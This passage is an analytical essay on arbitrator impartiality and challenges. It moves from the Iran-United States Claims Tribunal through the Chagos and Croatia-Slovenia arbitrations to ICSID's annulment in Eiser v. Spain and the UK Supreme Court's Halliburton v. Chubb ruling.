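In April 1984 the full tribunal decided that dual Iranian-American citizens could bring claims against Iran if their American nationality was dominant. Mangård sat in that case with Mahmoud Kashani and Shafei Shafeiei, two of the Iranian members (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1984). The Iranian members dissented fiercely and reportedly suspected that many claimants came from powerful families that had supported the deposed Shah.

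On 3 September Kashani and Shafeiei physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal. According to Franchini (1994), in *International Arbitration Under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules*, they wanted to stop him from continuing to sit because they considered him partial. Commentators often cite the April decision as a cause.

The United States formally challenged both men, and Lagergren suspended proceedings on 19 September. During the suspension, a special chamber continued to approve settlements and issued awards worth $47 million. On 28 November Iran replaced Kashani and Shafeiei under the rule that lets a challenge end without a decision. The tribunal resumed work on 6 December.

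The standard was again justifiable doubts about impartiality or independence, which a physical attack on a colleague would surely have met. But the appointing authority did not have to rule. Iran could remove its appointees without admitting they had done anything wrong, which probably made it easier for Iran to stay in the tribunal. The drawback is that the worst misconduct in the tribunal's history produced no reasoned decision.

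Iran lost two appointees, but the attack may have partly worked. After 1984 the members were reluctant to push ahead with the claims of dual nationals, which Iran resented most, and many of those cases waited until the 1990s.

### The American challenge to Judge Broms

In 2001 the United States challenged Broms, a neutral member. *Challenge of Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal Judge Bengt Broms* (2001) connects the dispute to Case A28, decided on 19 December 2000, in which the United States complained that Iran had stopped refilling the security account. Broms published a separate opinion, which the United States said revealed the tribunal's secret deliberations.

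The appointing authority was now Robert Jennings, a former President of the International Court of Justice. He dismissed the challenge on 7 May 2001. The rules did not make a breach of secrecy a separate ground for removal, so the United States had to show that the opinion raised justifiable doubts about Broms's impartiality or independence.

That is a gap in the standard, because a member can damage the tribunal without favouring either party. Colleagues who expect their remarks to be published will speak less freely. A published opinion at least reaches both sides at once, unlike the private leak to one government that later disrupted the arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia.

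Iran has also filed formal challenges against neutral members. Willem Haak, a later appointing authority, rejected two challenges to President Krzysztof Skubiszewski while the full tribunal was deciding a large case between the governments. All nine members nevertheless signed the resulting partial award in 2009. Iran criticized Haak harshly, but it was now using the procedure it had tried to bypass in 1982.

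### How the national members voted

*A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal’s Jurisprudence* counts dissents in 312 partial and final awards, leaving out those that recorded settlements.

| Side that won | Awards | With an American dissent | With an Iranian dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 167 | 40 (24%) | 150 (90%) |
| Iranian | 145 | 36 (25%) | 12 (8%) |

Brower told Boza that, with one odd exception, no Iranian member had ever voted against Iran's position. This appears to be an exaggeration, since the table shows 17 awards won by the American side without an Iranian dissent. In some of those cases, however, Iran's government was not the respondent, or Iran lost on terms broadly favourable to it. Iranian members dissented in all but three of the 149 decisions in which an American claimant won money.

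The study finds that virtually every separate opinion by a national member favoured the side that had appointed its author. The American members dissented about equally often whichever side won, but many of their dissents from American victories came from Howard Holtzmann, who thought successful claimants should recover more of their legal costs, so these dissents also supported the American side.

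Selection explains these figures less well than it explains the votes of judges ad hoc, because governments named their members to hear hundreds of different cases rather than a single case. The method of appointment alone also cannot explain how the Iranian members voted, since both governments used the same method and the American members accepted three-quarters of Iran's wins.

It would be fairer to compare cases in which each group judged its own government. Most claims came from American companies and individuals, so American members who voted against their own side were usually voting against private parties, while Iranian members who did so were voting against the state that had appointed them. Mosk cites the American members' support for a $500 million award to Iran as evidence of their independence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the award carried out an earlier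 decision from which all three had dissented.

If the American member is impartial and the Iranian member is partisan, Iran could win without the chair whenever the American member sincerely agreed with its case, while the American side could almost never win without the chair. Mosk recognized that an arbitrator who wants to be impartial faces a difficult problem when the other party's appointee acts as a partisan, but he proposed no solution.

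### Evidence of government control

Some of the Iranian members had worked in the legal office that handled Iran's claims before the tribunal. Mosk also recounts a conversation between the two governments' representatives. The Iranian had heard that Washington was about to withdraw one of the American members, and the American, Arthur Rovine, replied that his government had no power to do so. The Iranian asked what would happen if the member wanted to stay for ten years, and Rovine said that he could. The Iranian shook his head, then mentioned that Iran was thinking of withdrawing some Iranian employees of the tribunal's registry, who were supposed to work for neither government.

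American members also served longer. By July 2009 they had served for an average of about fifteen years, neutral members for ten and Iranian members for seven and a half. The replacements after the assault account for some of the difference, and short terms do not prove that Iran dismissed members for their votes. But a member who expects to go home soon has more reason to worry about how the government there will receive a ruling.

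Brower thinks it would be personally dangerous for an Iranian member to vote against Iran. He spent decades on the American side, and he presents this as an inference from the voting record, not as something a colleague told him. Such danger would explain the record, but so would sincere loyalty to the revolution. The Iranian side believed that the Americans were no more independent, and the Iranian members wrote of "so-called 'neutral' arbitrators". Their suspicion of the neutral members had some basis, since nearly all of the early ones came from western Europe.

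### Why neither state could block the tribunal

Franchini credits the tribunal's survival largely to its rules on impartiality and equal treatment. The rules helped, especially by letting an outside authority fill empty seats and decide challenges. But they did not make every member impartial, as the Iranian members' votes show, and the most serious crisis ended without a ruling.

The money in the account probably mattered more. Americans who won awards were paid from it and did not have to find Iranian property to seize, and by mid-1992 all of them had been paid in full. If Iran had left, the money would have stayed in the account, and Iran would have lost its chance to argue against each payment. American claimants also had little reason to leave, since the Accords had closed American courts to them.

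A national member also could not stop a chamber by staying away or not signing its awards, because two members were enough for a majority. Shafeiei (1983) wrote angry memos to Lagergren about what Chamber Two had done in his absence that July, and explained why his signature was missing from its awards. He accused the neutral chair, a former chief justice of France, of illegal acts.

Both states also gained from staying. Iran won around $1 billion in claims and counterclaims. Many parties settled, and American claimants had received $2.14 billion by 1998, only $495 million of it from contested cases. Iran sometimes settled to keep the tribunal from setting a precedent that other claimants could use, and it could influence those negotiations only by continuing to take part.

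The security account does not fully explain why the tribunal has lasted, because the tribunal carried on after Iran stopped refilling the account in the 1990s. By then the members had decided most of the large private claims. The few cases left are nearly all Iranian claims against the United States, so Iran now has the stronger reason to keep the tribunal open.

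## Two inter-state arbitrations: Mauritius v. United Kingdom and Croatia v. Slovenia

States can also set up a tribunal for a single dispute, usually with five members. Each side appoints one, and the other three are neutral. A loyal appointee provides one of the three votes needed for a majority, compared with one of eight on the full bench of the International Court of Justice. These tribunals rarely have a fund like Iran's security account to give a losing state a reason to stay. In 2011 Mauritius tried and failed to remove Britain's appointee because of his past work for the British government. In 2015 Croatia abandoned an arbitration with Slovenia after newspapers published recordings of Slovenia's appointee and one of its representatives secretly planning how to influence the other arbitrators.

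### Greenwood's ties to the British government

Britain administers the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, which Mauritius claims. In April 2010 Britain banned fishing in more than half a million square kilometres of sea around the islands. That December Mauritius began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Mauritius appointed Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge, and Britain appointed Christopher Greenwood, a British judge of the International Court of Justice. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court for maritime disputes, appointed the three neutral arbitrators.

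The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organization in The Hague that provides staff and hearing rooms for arbitrations, handled the paperwork. Its *Reasoned Decision on Challenge* (2011) records that Mauritius praised Greenwood's personal qualities and alleged an appearance of bias, not actual bias. Mauritius relied on two sets of facts.

The first was his career as a barrister. Between 1992 and 2008 Greenwood had represented Britain in many cases, including some about war, national security and counter-terrorism. At least one of them fell within the three years before his appointment.

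The second was more recent. In March 2011, two months after Britain appointed him as arbitrator, Greenwood sat on a panel that interviewed candidates for Legal Adviser to the Foreign Office. The Legal Adviser has overall responsibility for the ministry's lawyers, including their work on the Chagos case.

Greenwood replied that he had never advised anyone about the islands. He had argued against the British government and advised or represented more than twenty other states. He had agreed to join the panel in December 2010, before anyone approached him about the arbitration, and he said the government had wanted him because he no longer worked for it. Rosalyn Higgins had served on the same kind of panel in 2005 while a judge of the Court. Mauritius answered that Higgins had not been judging a case run by the ministry whose lawyer she was helping to choose.

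The other four arbitrators decided the challenge, so Mauritius's appointee, Wolfrum, took part while Britain's did not. The tribunal's president would have had a casting vote in a tie, but all four signed the decision rejecting the challenge.

### A standard taken from state practice

Mauritius wanted the arbitrators to ask whether a reasonable and informed person would doubt Greenwood's impartiality. It relied on guidelines from the International Bar Association, a private organization of lawyers, under which recently serving as a party's counsel may be a conflict of interest. Britain argued that only earlier involvement in the dispute itself should count, and that if the arbitrators did use a hypothetical observer, it should be a "reasonable State".

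The arbitrators took the wording of their test from arbitration rules but most of its content from Britain's argument. A state that challenges an arbitrator must prove, under the standards that apply in cases between states, that there are justifiable grounds for doubting his independence and impartiality. In practice, this meant the standards of the International Court of Justice and the law of the sea tribunal. The arbitrators set the guidelines aside because Mauritius had not shown that states had adopted them or treated them as law. They also feared that Mauritius's experts were judging appearances without any legal criteria, which risked "a wholly subjective standard".

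The arbitrators argued mainly from the structure of the Convention, which lets states take the same kind of dispute to either standing court or to arbitration. They thought its drafters could not have intended different rules on independence for each.

Mauritius replied that one judge's opinion carries much less weight on a large bench, that voters at the UN elect judges without knowing which cases will follow, and that most cases do not involve a judge's own country. A state, by contrast, picks an arbitrator for a dispute it already knows about. The arbitrators summarized this argument but did not answer it directly. The differences Mauritius described are reasons to demand more of an arbitrator than of an elected judge.

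The precedents were also a poor match. The arbitrators cited the Court's decisions on Padilla Nervo and Elaraby, but the judges' home states, Mexico and Egypt, were not parties to those proceedings, whereas Britain was a party to this one. The arbitrators also accepted that the Court's President had persuaded Zafrulla Khan to withdraw from the South West Africa case, but they did not think this weakened the Court's decision to let Padilla Nervo sit.

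Britain's better evidence was a written opinion by Gilbert Guillaume, the former President of the Court. He wrote that many judges had once been ministers or government lawyers, and concluded that close past relations with a party did not disqualify them. Britain also noted that Arthur Watts, a former Legal Adviser to the Foreign Office, had served as its arbitrator in a case against Ireland without objection. The arbitrators were rightly cautious about that example, because a state may choose not to object for reasons it never reveals.

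### Why the challenge failed

Greenwood's work as a barrister was easy to excuse under this standard because none of it concerned the Chagos Islands. But recent work for a client can be a problem outside private arbitration too. The Court's own Practice Direction VII discourages states from choosing judges ad hoc who have recently been counsel before it. The arbitrators quoted the direction in a footnote but didn't discuss whether the reason behind it applied to Greenwood.

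They examined the interview panel "with special care" because he was already an arbitrator when it met. They found that he had given no legal advice, had assessed only one aspect of the candidates' suitability, and had finished after two days. In their view, such a brief task did not create a relationship with the government or continue an old one.

That is probably right about Greenwood's independence but less convincing about appearances. He was helping one side choose the head of its legal team while he was judging its case. He could have left the panel in January 2011 with little inconvenience to anyone. A rule against arbitrators taking on any new task for a party during a case would be easy to follow, and nobody would need to decide how much a two-day task matters.

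In March 2015 the tribunal declined to decide whether Britain was the "coastal State" entitled to regulate the waters, according to *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015), a summary by the law firm JHA. The vote was three to two, with Greenwood in the majority and Wolfrum in the minority. Greenwood also joined a unanimous finding that Britain had breached the Convention when it created the protected area. If Mauritius had won its challenge to Greenwood, Britain would have appointed someone else, so the vote might have gone the same way.

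Russia succeeded with a different kind of challenge in 2024, in an arbitration that Ukraine had brought under the same part of the Convention over the detention of its naval vessels. Russia objected to Wolfrum and the tribunal's president, Donald McRae, both neutral members this time, because each had voted for a declaration about the war in Ukraine by the Institute of International Law, a scholarly body. The Permanent Court of Arbitration records that two of the three unchallenged members voted to uphold the challenges. Mealey's lists a dissent by Greenwood, Ukraine's appointee, so the majority must have been Russia's appointee and the one remaining neutral member, whose vote in effect decided the outcome.

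A separate opinion published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration objected that the declaration dealt only with the invasion of February 2022, and the ships had been detained earlier. The two rulings, made by different arbitrators, don't establish a rule, but they fit the distinction Buergenthal drew in Elaraby's case between work done for a government and an opinion a judge has expressed personally.

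### The calls between Sekolec and Drenik

Croatia and Slovenia had disagreed about their border since Yugoslavia broke up in 1991. Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004 and then held up Croatia's membership talks because of the dispute. The EU helped them reach a bargain, which their prime ministers signed on 4 November 2009. Slovenia would stop blocking the talks, and both countries would accept a tribunal's decision on the border and on Slovenia's access to the high seas. Croatia joined the EU in July 2013, during the arbitration.

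The two states agreed on three neutral members: Guillaume as president, Bruno Simma and the British professor Vaughan Lowe. Slovenia appointed Jernej Sekolec, and Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas. The tribunal held its hearing in June 2014 and began its secret deliberations.

The first sign of trouble came in April 2015, when Slovenia's foreign minister reportedly told a television interviewer that he had "unofficial information" that the tribunal would give Slovenia contact with the high seas. Croatia demanded an explanation. Slovenia denied having any informal channel to the tribunal, and the arbitrators reminded the parties that private contact was forbidden. In July the arbitrators announced that they would give their award on 17 December.

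On 22 July 2015 a Croatian and a Serbian newspaper published recordings of two phone calls between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's two agents, the officials who represented it before the tribunal. The calls dated from November 2014 and January 2015. Nobody has established who recorded them. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016) reproduces excerpts in which the two did three things:

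- Sekolec described how other arbitrators were leaning.
- They discussed how he could win over Simma at a private dinner. Drenik advised him to raise a mild doubt and let Simma bring it up, because Guillaume would be suspicious if it came from Sekolec. "Yes, I will work on Simma," he said.
- They planned to copy her arguments into new files on his computer, so that he would appear to be their author.

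Slovenia later admitted that Sekolec had also given Drenik draft summaries of the two sides' arguments. Sekolec and the other arbitrators had signed declarations of independence and impartiality, and the agreed terms banned private contact about the case, but neither safeguard exposed the calls.

### Three resignations and a rebuilt tribunal

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Sekolec resigns |
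| 24 July | Croatia asks the tribunal to suspend the case |
| 26 July | Slovenia apologizes and reports that Drenik has resigned |
| 28 July | Slovenia appoints Ronny Abraham, then President of the International Court of Justice |
| 30 July | Vukas resigns, and Croatia announces that it will no longer apply the arbitration agreement |
| 31 July | Abraham resigns |
| 25 September | Guillaume appoints Rolf Einar Fife of Norway and Nicolas Michel of Switzerland |

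Vukas said the withdrawal of his country, Croatia, had clearly dictated his own. That is a strange reason for an arbitrator who was supposed to be independent of Croatia, although he also shared its objections to the process.

Under the agreement, a state that lost its appointee could name another. If it did not, the tribunal's president filled the seat. Slovenia asked Guillaume, the president, to replace Abraham, and Croatia named nobody. The rebuilt tribunal therefore had no member whom either state had chosen alone, and Croatia could not stop the case by leaving its seat empty.

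### Why the arbitration could go on

Croatia refused to take part any further, so only Slovenia appeared at a hearing in March 2016. On 30 June the tribunal ruled unanimously that Slovenia had breached the agreement but that the arbitration would continue.

The arbitrators first considered whether they had the power to decide. Croatia argued that it had ended the arbitration agreement and that the tribunal therefore could not rule on whether the termination was valid. The arbitrators relied on the long-established principle that a tribunal can rule on its own jurisdiction. Otherwise any state could escape an arbitration by announcing that it was over, much as Iran had tried to remove Judge Mangård by declaring him disqualified.

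They then considered whether the misconduct had irreparably damaged the case. Croatia feared that Slovenia had secretly added new evidence to the file. The arbitrators found two documents from Sekolec, a note he had shared with his colleagues and a list of evidence that had reached only the registry, and released both to the parties. Neither contained any fact or argument missing from the official pleadings. The new tribunal promised to ignore the views of both departed appointees and consider the whole case afresh, and it offered to consider reopening the oral hearings.

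There were few precedents. In an arbitration over the Buraimi Oasis in the 1950s, three of the five members resigned, leaving only the two implicated in misconduct, so the tribunal collapsed. In *Pey Casado v. Chile*, an investment case, an arbitrator leaked part of a draft decision to the side that had appointed him. He resigned, the tribunal gave the draft to the other side too, and the case continued with new members. The Croatian case was much closer to *Pey Casado*.

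The hardest question was whether Slovenia's cheating gave Croatia a right to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may seek to end a treaty after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Slovenia argued that Drenik had acted without permission, but the arbitrators held Slovenia responsible because she was acting as its agent. They also held that a breach justifies termination only if it defeats the treaty's purpose. This treaty was meant to settle the border, and a rebuilt tribunal could still do that.

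This reading is open to criticism. Under the Vienna Convention, the test is whether the violated provision is essential, and the arbitrators themselves noted that it doesn't mention the gravity of the breach. The provisions that stop one side from secretly helping an arbitrator seem to be among the most essential to an arbitration. Under the tribunal's approach, a state that cheats can keep the arbitration going as long as someone discovers the cheating before the award and the tribunal can find new members.

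Croatia's reading would have had a worse result, though. Slovenia had already given up its leverage over Croatia's EU membership, and Croatia would have kept the benefit without settling the border. A state that expected to lose would also have a reason to welcome a scandal, or even look for one. Croatia had worried in June 2015, before the recordings appeared, that the award might go against it. Zoran Milanović, prime minister when Croatia withdrew, later called the withdrawal one of his favourite decisions and described the original agreement as the product of blackmail. His remarks suggest that the phone calls were not Croatia's only reason for leaving.

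The consequences for Slovenia were modest. The arbitrators declared that it had breached the agreement and told it to advance the extra costs for the time being.

### The 2017 award

The rebuilt tribunal gave a unanimous award on 29 June 2017, about eighteen months later than planned. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Determines Land and Maritime Boundaries in Final Award* (2017) summarizes the result. The two states had already agreed on more than 90% of the land border. Slovenia received most of the disputed bay, including three-quarters of the line across its mouth. It also received free passage through a corridor of Croatian waters about 2.5 nautical miles wide, which the tribunal called Slovenia's "junction" with the high seas. Croatia won the dispute over the border along the Dragonja River.

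In the first recorded call, Drenik had repeated a prediction by Alain Pellet, one of Slovenia's lawyers, that Slovenia would get most of the bay and the junction but lose on the Dragonja. The award matched that prediction, which Pellet had based on how he expected Guillaume to think. The legal arguments may therefore have favored this outcome all along, and Sekolec's efforts may have changed nothing. A suspicious Croatian could equally conclude that the new tribunal, which shared three of its five members with the old one, had finished the old one's work.

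The agreement gave both countries six months to implement the award. Croatia has refused to apply it, and still maintains that the arbitration ended in 2015. Slovenia sued Croatia in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in January 2020 that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute. The tribunal had continued after Croatia withdrew, but it could not put the new border into effect, because that requires both governments to cooperate.

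### What new members could not repair

Replacing Sekolec removed his vote and stopped the flow of information to Slovenia. The arbitrators could also check the documents he had submitted, but not what he had said to colleagues in private. They argued that his influence must have been small because every member knew the evidence well and Vukas was there to argue the other way. That is a reasonable response to the concern that he might have planted facts, but a weaker one to the plan for the dinner with Simma, which was to leave Simma with a slight doubt that he would think was his own.

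The three remaining neutral members were also judging whether they themselves had been influenced. They noted that no one had questioned their impartiality. Croatia had not formally challenged any of them, but it had written that no reasonable person could rule out an effect on others in the process. An outside authority, like the one that decides challenges at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, would have been better placed to judge whether there had been such an effect. Replacing all five members would also have removed the doubt, but with more delay.

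Appointing new members could not remove the inside knowledge Slovenia had gained, either. If the tribunal had reopened the hearings, Slovenia's lawyers might have known which arguments had troubled Guillaume, Lowe and Simma, while Croatia's would have had to guess. In *Pey Casado* the tribunal could restore the balance by handing over the leaked draft, but months of conversation are much harder to disclose in full.

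They also could not restore Croatia's trust. The *Press release on Arbitral Tribunal’s decision* (2016) from Croatia's Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs called the partial award a "missed opportunity" to restore confidence in the tribunal. A party can also distrust the replacements. Russia won the removal of two arbitrators in 2024 and then claimed that the tribunal was improperly constituted. *Russia Loses Challenge To Hague Tribunal In Ukraine Case* (Hanson, 2025) reported that a majority of the arbitrators rejected the claim.

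Replacement also works only if the misconduct comes to light in time. The recordings appeared five months before the planned award. In a commercial dispute between the businessman Bernard Tapie and a bank, the misconduct emerged after the award, and in 2015 a Paris court annulled it because an arbitrator had hidden his ties to Tapie and dominated his colleagues. States may not be able to get an award annulled. When Mauritius warned that a Dutch court might annul an award in which Greenwood took part, the arbitrators saw no basis in the Convention for Dutch courts to intervene. If the calls had stayed secret until 2016, Croatia might have had no court in which to challenge a tainted award.

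## Undisclosed ties: Eiser v. Spain and Halliburton v. Chubb

Many undisclosed ties are more ordinary than those in the Tapie case, such as when an arbitrator works with an expert witness in another case or takes a second appointment from one of the parties. Two rulings on such omissions in 2020 had opposite results. In June an annulment committee threw out an award of €128 million against Spain because an arbitrator had not revealed how often he worked with the winning side's experts. In November the UK Supreme Court found that an arbitrator in an insurance dispute had broken a legal duty of disclosure, but let him stay.

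### Challenges under the ICSID Convention

Spain lost an investor–state arbitration, a type of case in which a foreign company sues a government over harm to its investment. States usually consent to such claims in advance, in treaties that promise fair treatment to each other's investors. Many go to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, under a convention that took effect in 1966.

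National courts cannot set aside an ICSID award. The loser can only ask a new committee of three to annul it. The president of the World Bank, who chairs ICSID's Administrative Council, appoints the committee's members. The committee cannot correct mistakes of law or fact. It can annul an award on five grounds, which include an improperly constituted tribunal and a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure.

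Three articles of the Convention govern challenges to an arbitrator during a case:

- Article 14(1) requires people who can be relied on to exercise "independent judgment". It also requires impartiality, because the equally authentic Spanish text uses that word, as Reed Smith's *Challenges to arbitrators under the ICSID Convention and Rules* (2019) explains.
- Article 57 lets a party propose an arbitrator's disqualification for a "manifest lack" of those qualities.
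- Article 58 gives the decision to the other arbitrators. The Chairman decides if they split evenly, or if the challenge covers a majority of the tribunal.

Unlike at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, whether a challenged arbitrator stays on the case therefore usually depends on two colleagues who may meet him again in other cases, sometimes as opposing counsel.

### Blue Bank, Burlington and the appearance of bias

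For decades, challengers had to show far more than a suspicious appearance. The earliest decision on ICSID's list, from 1982, concerned Indonesia's challenge to an arbitrator who had once given tax advice to the man controlling the claimant companies. The other two arbitrators rejected the challenge, holding that an appearance of partiality was not enough and that a manifest lack of the required qualities had to be highly probable, not just possible.

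The standard changed in late 2013, when Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, upheld two challenges in a month. In *Blue Bank v. Venezuela*, each side had challenged the other's appointee, so the decision went to Kim. Venezuela's appointee resigned. Blue Bank's appointee, José María Alonso, was a partner in the Madrid office of the law firm Baker & McKenzie, and other offices of the firm were representing a different investor in a separate case against Venezuela. Alonso did not work on that case, but he sat on the firm's international arbitration committee, and his pay did not depend solely on the Madrid office's results. Kim disqualified him because he thought the two cases would probably raise similar questions, so Alonso might have to rule on points that his firm was arguing in the other case.

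In *Burlington v. Ecuador*, Ecuador complained that Burlington's law firm had appointed Francisco Orrego Vicuña in eight cases since 2007. Kim found that Ecuador had raised this too late. But in his reply to the challenge, Orrego Vicuña had accused Ecuador's lawyers of mishandling confidential information from another case. The accusation did not address the complaint about his appointments, and Kim held that it created an obvious appearance of bias against Ecuador.

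Under Kim's test in *Blue Bank*, a challenge succeeds if a third party who reasonably evaluated the facts would find an "evident or obvious appearance of lack of impartiality". The challenger does not have to prove actual bias, but a party's own suspicions are not enough. The word "manifest" now refers to how easily an outsider could see the problem. In March 2014, the two remaining arbitrators in *Caratube v. Kazakhstan* became the first to uphold a challenge to a colleague.

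### How many challenges succeed

ICSID's *Decisions on Disqualification* lists 128 decisions up to February 2026. Tribunals or the Chairman upheld eight challenges and rejected 119. One entry shows no outcome. The successful challenges are unevenly spread.

| Period | Decisions | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 to October 2013 | 36 | 1 |
| November 2013 to March 2014 | 6 | 3 |
| April 2014 to early December 2022 | 67 | 0 |
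| Late December 2022 to February 2026 | 19 | 4 |

None of the next 67 decisions upheld a challenge, which suggests that the new test did not make removal easier on its own. The four recent successes might reflect a stricter attitude among arbitrators, but nineteen decisions are too few to be sure.

The decisions come from 100 cases, about 9% of the 1,118 that ICSID had registered by 30 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). This share understates how often parties object, because the list leaves out challenges that end when the arbitrator resigns. In an older count of more than a hundred challenges, about a quarter ended in resignation. The list also omits at least one rejected challenge, a 2017 decision about Stanimir Alexandrov, the arbitrator Spain complained about.

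### Alexandrov and the Brattle Group

Eiser, a British company, and an affiliate in Luxembourg had invested in Spanish solar power plants. They sued when Spain changed the rules on payments to renewable energy producers. Their appointee to the three-member tribunal was Alexandrov, who led the international arbitration practice at the law firm Sidley Austin. They hired the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, and one of its principals, Carlos Lapuerta, to calculate their losses and analyse the regulations. On 4 May 2017 the tribunal unanimously found that Spain had treated the investors unfairly, and awarded them €128 million.

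Two months later, the trade press reported that Pakistan had challenged Alexandrov in another case, *Tethyan Copper*, over his work with Brattle. Spain applied for annulment that July. ICSID's *Decision on the Kingdom of Spain’s Application for Annulment* (2020) sets out what the committee found:

- In at least eight other cases, Alexandrov was counsel for a party that had also hired Brattle.
- Alexandrov and Lapuerta had worked for the same side in four cases, one of them a confidential commercial arbitration. Two of the four were still going on while Alexandrov was judging Lapuerta's evidence against Spain.
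- At the same time, he was also working with a different Brattle expert in a case for Peru.

Alexandrov disclosed none of this. He had signed the standard ICSID declaration, which requires arbitrators to disclose any circumstance that might lead a party to question their independent judgment, including any that arises during the case.

The companies argued that clients choose experts, that experts give their own opinions, and that people in a small profession inevitably meet again. An earlier tribunal had made the last point, saying that arbitrators are not "disembodied spirits dwelling on Mars". The committee accepted that some contact is unavoidable. But counsel and a damages expert work closely on a case, and an arbitrator is supposed to keep a distance from every witness.

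The simultaneous cases posed a more specific danger. If Alexandrov had written in the award that Lapuerta's calculations for Eiser were unreliable, opposing lawyers in one of his own cases could have quoted the criticism against his client. He therefore had a reason to think well of Lapuerta, even if he never noticed it. The committee said he "may not even have been conscious" of the effects, and did not accuse him of deliberate favouritism.

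### Why the committee annulled the award

The committee took three steps, borrowed from an earlier case between the energy company EDF and Argentina.

First, the committee asked whether Spain had waited too long and so lost its right to object. The companies pointed to public awards and press reports that named both men, and to Alexandrov's CV, which listed some of the states he had represented. One of the awards was in the file of Spain's case, but it dated from 2007, seven years before Alexandrov's appointment, so Spain could not have learned from it that the two men were still working together. The committee held that the companies had to prove Spain knew or should have known the full extent of the relationship, and that they had not done so.

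Second, it applied the *Blue Bank* test and found a manifest appearance of bias. Two earlier challenges to Alexandrov had not led to his disqualification. In *Tethyan Copper*, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration had called his relationship with Brattle normal for the profession, and his two colleagues rejected Pakistan's challenge. The tribunal later ordered Pakistan to pay more than $5 billion. In *SolEs Badajoz*, another solar case against Spain, his two colleagues split evenly on the challenge. One of them was Joan Donoghue, then a judge of the International Court of Justice. Alexandrov resigned before the Chairman could decide, because he did not want to sit with a colleague who might doubt his impartiality.

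The committee distinguished both cases. In *Tethyan Copper* the expert was someone else, whom Alexandrov said he had worked with only once, and the other arbitrators knew about the connection. In *SolEs Badajoz* he was not working with Lapuerta at the same time. Despite these differences, *Tethyan Copper* shows that experienced lawyers could look at Alexandrov's work with Brattle and see nothing unusual.

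Third, the committee asked whether the apparent bias could have affected the award. It noted that the tribunal had adopted Brattle's damages model in full. The unanimous vote did not help the companies, because arbitrators influence one another in private. If the other two had known about the relationship, they might have given less weight to Alexandrov's opinion of the model.

This third step gives an award little protection. Deliberations are secret, so no one can show that one arbitrator had no effect on the others. If a possible effect is enough, almost every award will fail once a committee finds a manifest appearance of bias. But requiring proof of an actual effect would be worse, because the losing party could never provide it.

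The committee annulled the whole award, including the finding that Spain had broken the treaty. It reasoned that no part of an award can stand if the tribunal was not impartial. That seems excessive if the problem affected only the damages calculation, but Brattle had also written two reports on Spain's regulations, so it may have influenced the finding on liability too.

The companies had to pay the committee's costs and Spain's legal fees, about $3.9 million and €275,000. Under the Convention, either side could submit the dispute to a new tribunal, so Spain had not won the underlying case. By the end of 2025, committees had annulled only 26 of 523 ICSID awards, nine of them in full, according to Linklaters' *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026).

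### Rokison's overlapping appointments

The other dispute began with the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Halliburton had provided cementing services on the rig, which Transocean owned. Both companies settled claims from people harmed by the disaster and asked the same insurer, Chubb, to reimburse them. Chubb refused, arguing that the settlements were unreasonable.

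Halliburton started an arbitration in London in January 2015, according to the law firm Travers Smith. Each side appointed one arbitrator, but the two could not agree on a chair, so the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed. Rokison then accepted two more appointments without telling Halliburton. Chubb appointed him in its dispute with Transocean, and Transocean and another insurer jointly chose him for theirs.

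These appointments may have given Chubb an advantage. Its lawyers could argue before Rokison in the Transocean case that a settlement was unreasonable, see which points interested him, and use what they learned against Halliburton. Halliburton's lawyers did not know about the other hearings and could not attend them. Rokison might also hear evidence about the disaster that neither Halliburton nor the other two arbitrators in Halliburton's case could examine. Chubb was also paying him for another case, although Transocean had agreed to him as well in the third arbitration.

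When Halliburton found out, it asked the High Court to remove him. The court refused, and Halliburton lost again in the Court of Appeal and, on 27 November 2020, in the Supreme Court.

### A breach without removal

English judges ask whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. The observer takes account of how international arbitration works, including the privacy of most proceedings.

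In *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court separated the duty to disclose from the grounds for removal. Arbitrators must disclose anything that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality. The New Zealand Dispute Resolution Centre notes in *Arbitrators, independence and impartiality* that this is a legal duty, and that it can cover ties that would not lead a court to remove the arbitrator.

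The judges also looked at different dates. They assessed the duty to disclose from the moment it arose, when Rokison accepted the second appointment. At that point nobody knew how much the cases would overlap, so the appointment might reasonably have suggested bias and he should have disclosed it. They assessed bias on the facts known in January 2017, when the High Court heard the application to remove him. By then, five things counted in his favour:

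1. The law on disclosure had been unclear.
2. The Transocean cases had begun several months after Halliburton's.
3. He had explained that a preliminary issue would probably end those cases, and had offered to consider resigning from them if it did not. Chubb was therefore unlikely to gain any advantage.
4. He had received no secret financial benefit.
5. Nothing suggested unconscious ill will towards Halliburton.

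The third reason was the most important, and it meant that the outcome depended partly on luck. If the preliminary issue had not been likely to end the Transocean cases, the arbitrator might have spent weeks hearing Chubb's evidence on the same disaster. The observer might then have reached the opposite conclusion, even though the arbitrator's failure to disclose would have been the same.

The first reason, uncertainty about the law, is harder to accept. It can excuse an arbitrator who honestly thought he had nothing to disclose, but it doesn't reduce the advantage that Chubb might have gained. No arbitrator in England can use this excuse again, because the Supreme Court has now settled the question.

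Confidentiality makes disclosure harder, because an arbitrator cannot freely tell one set of parties about another's private case. Mary Arden, one of the five judges, suggested that the arbitrator can usually disclose the other case by naming only the party common to both, here Chubb. Chubb could be taken to have agreed to that disclosure by proposing the second appointment.

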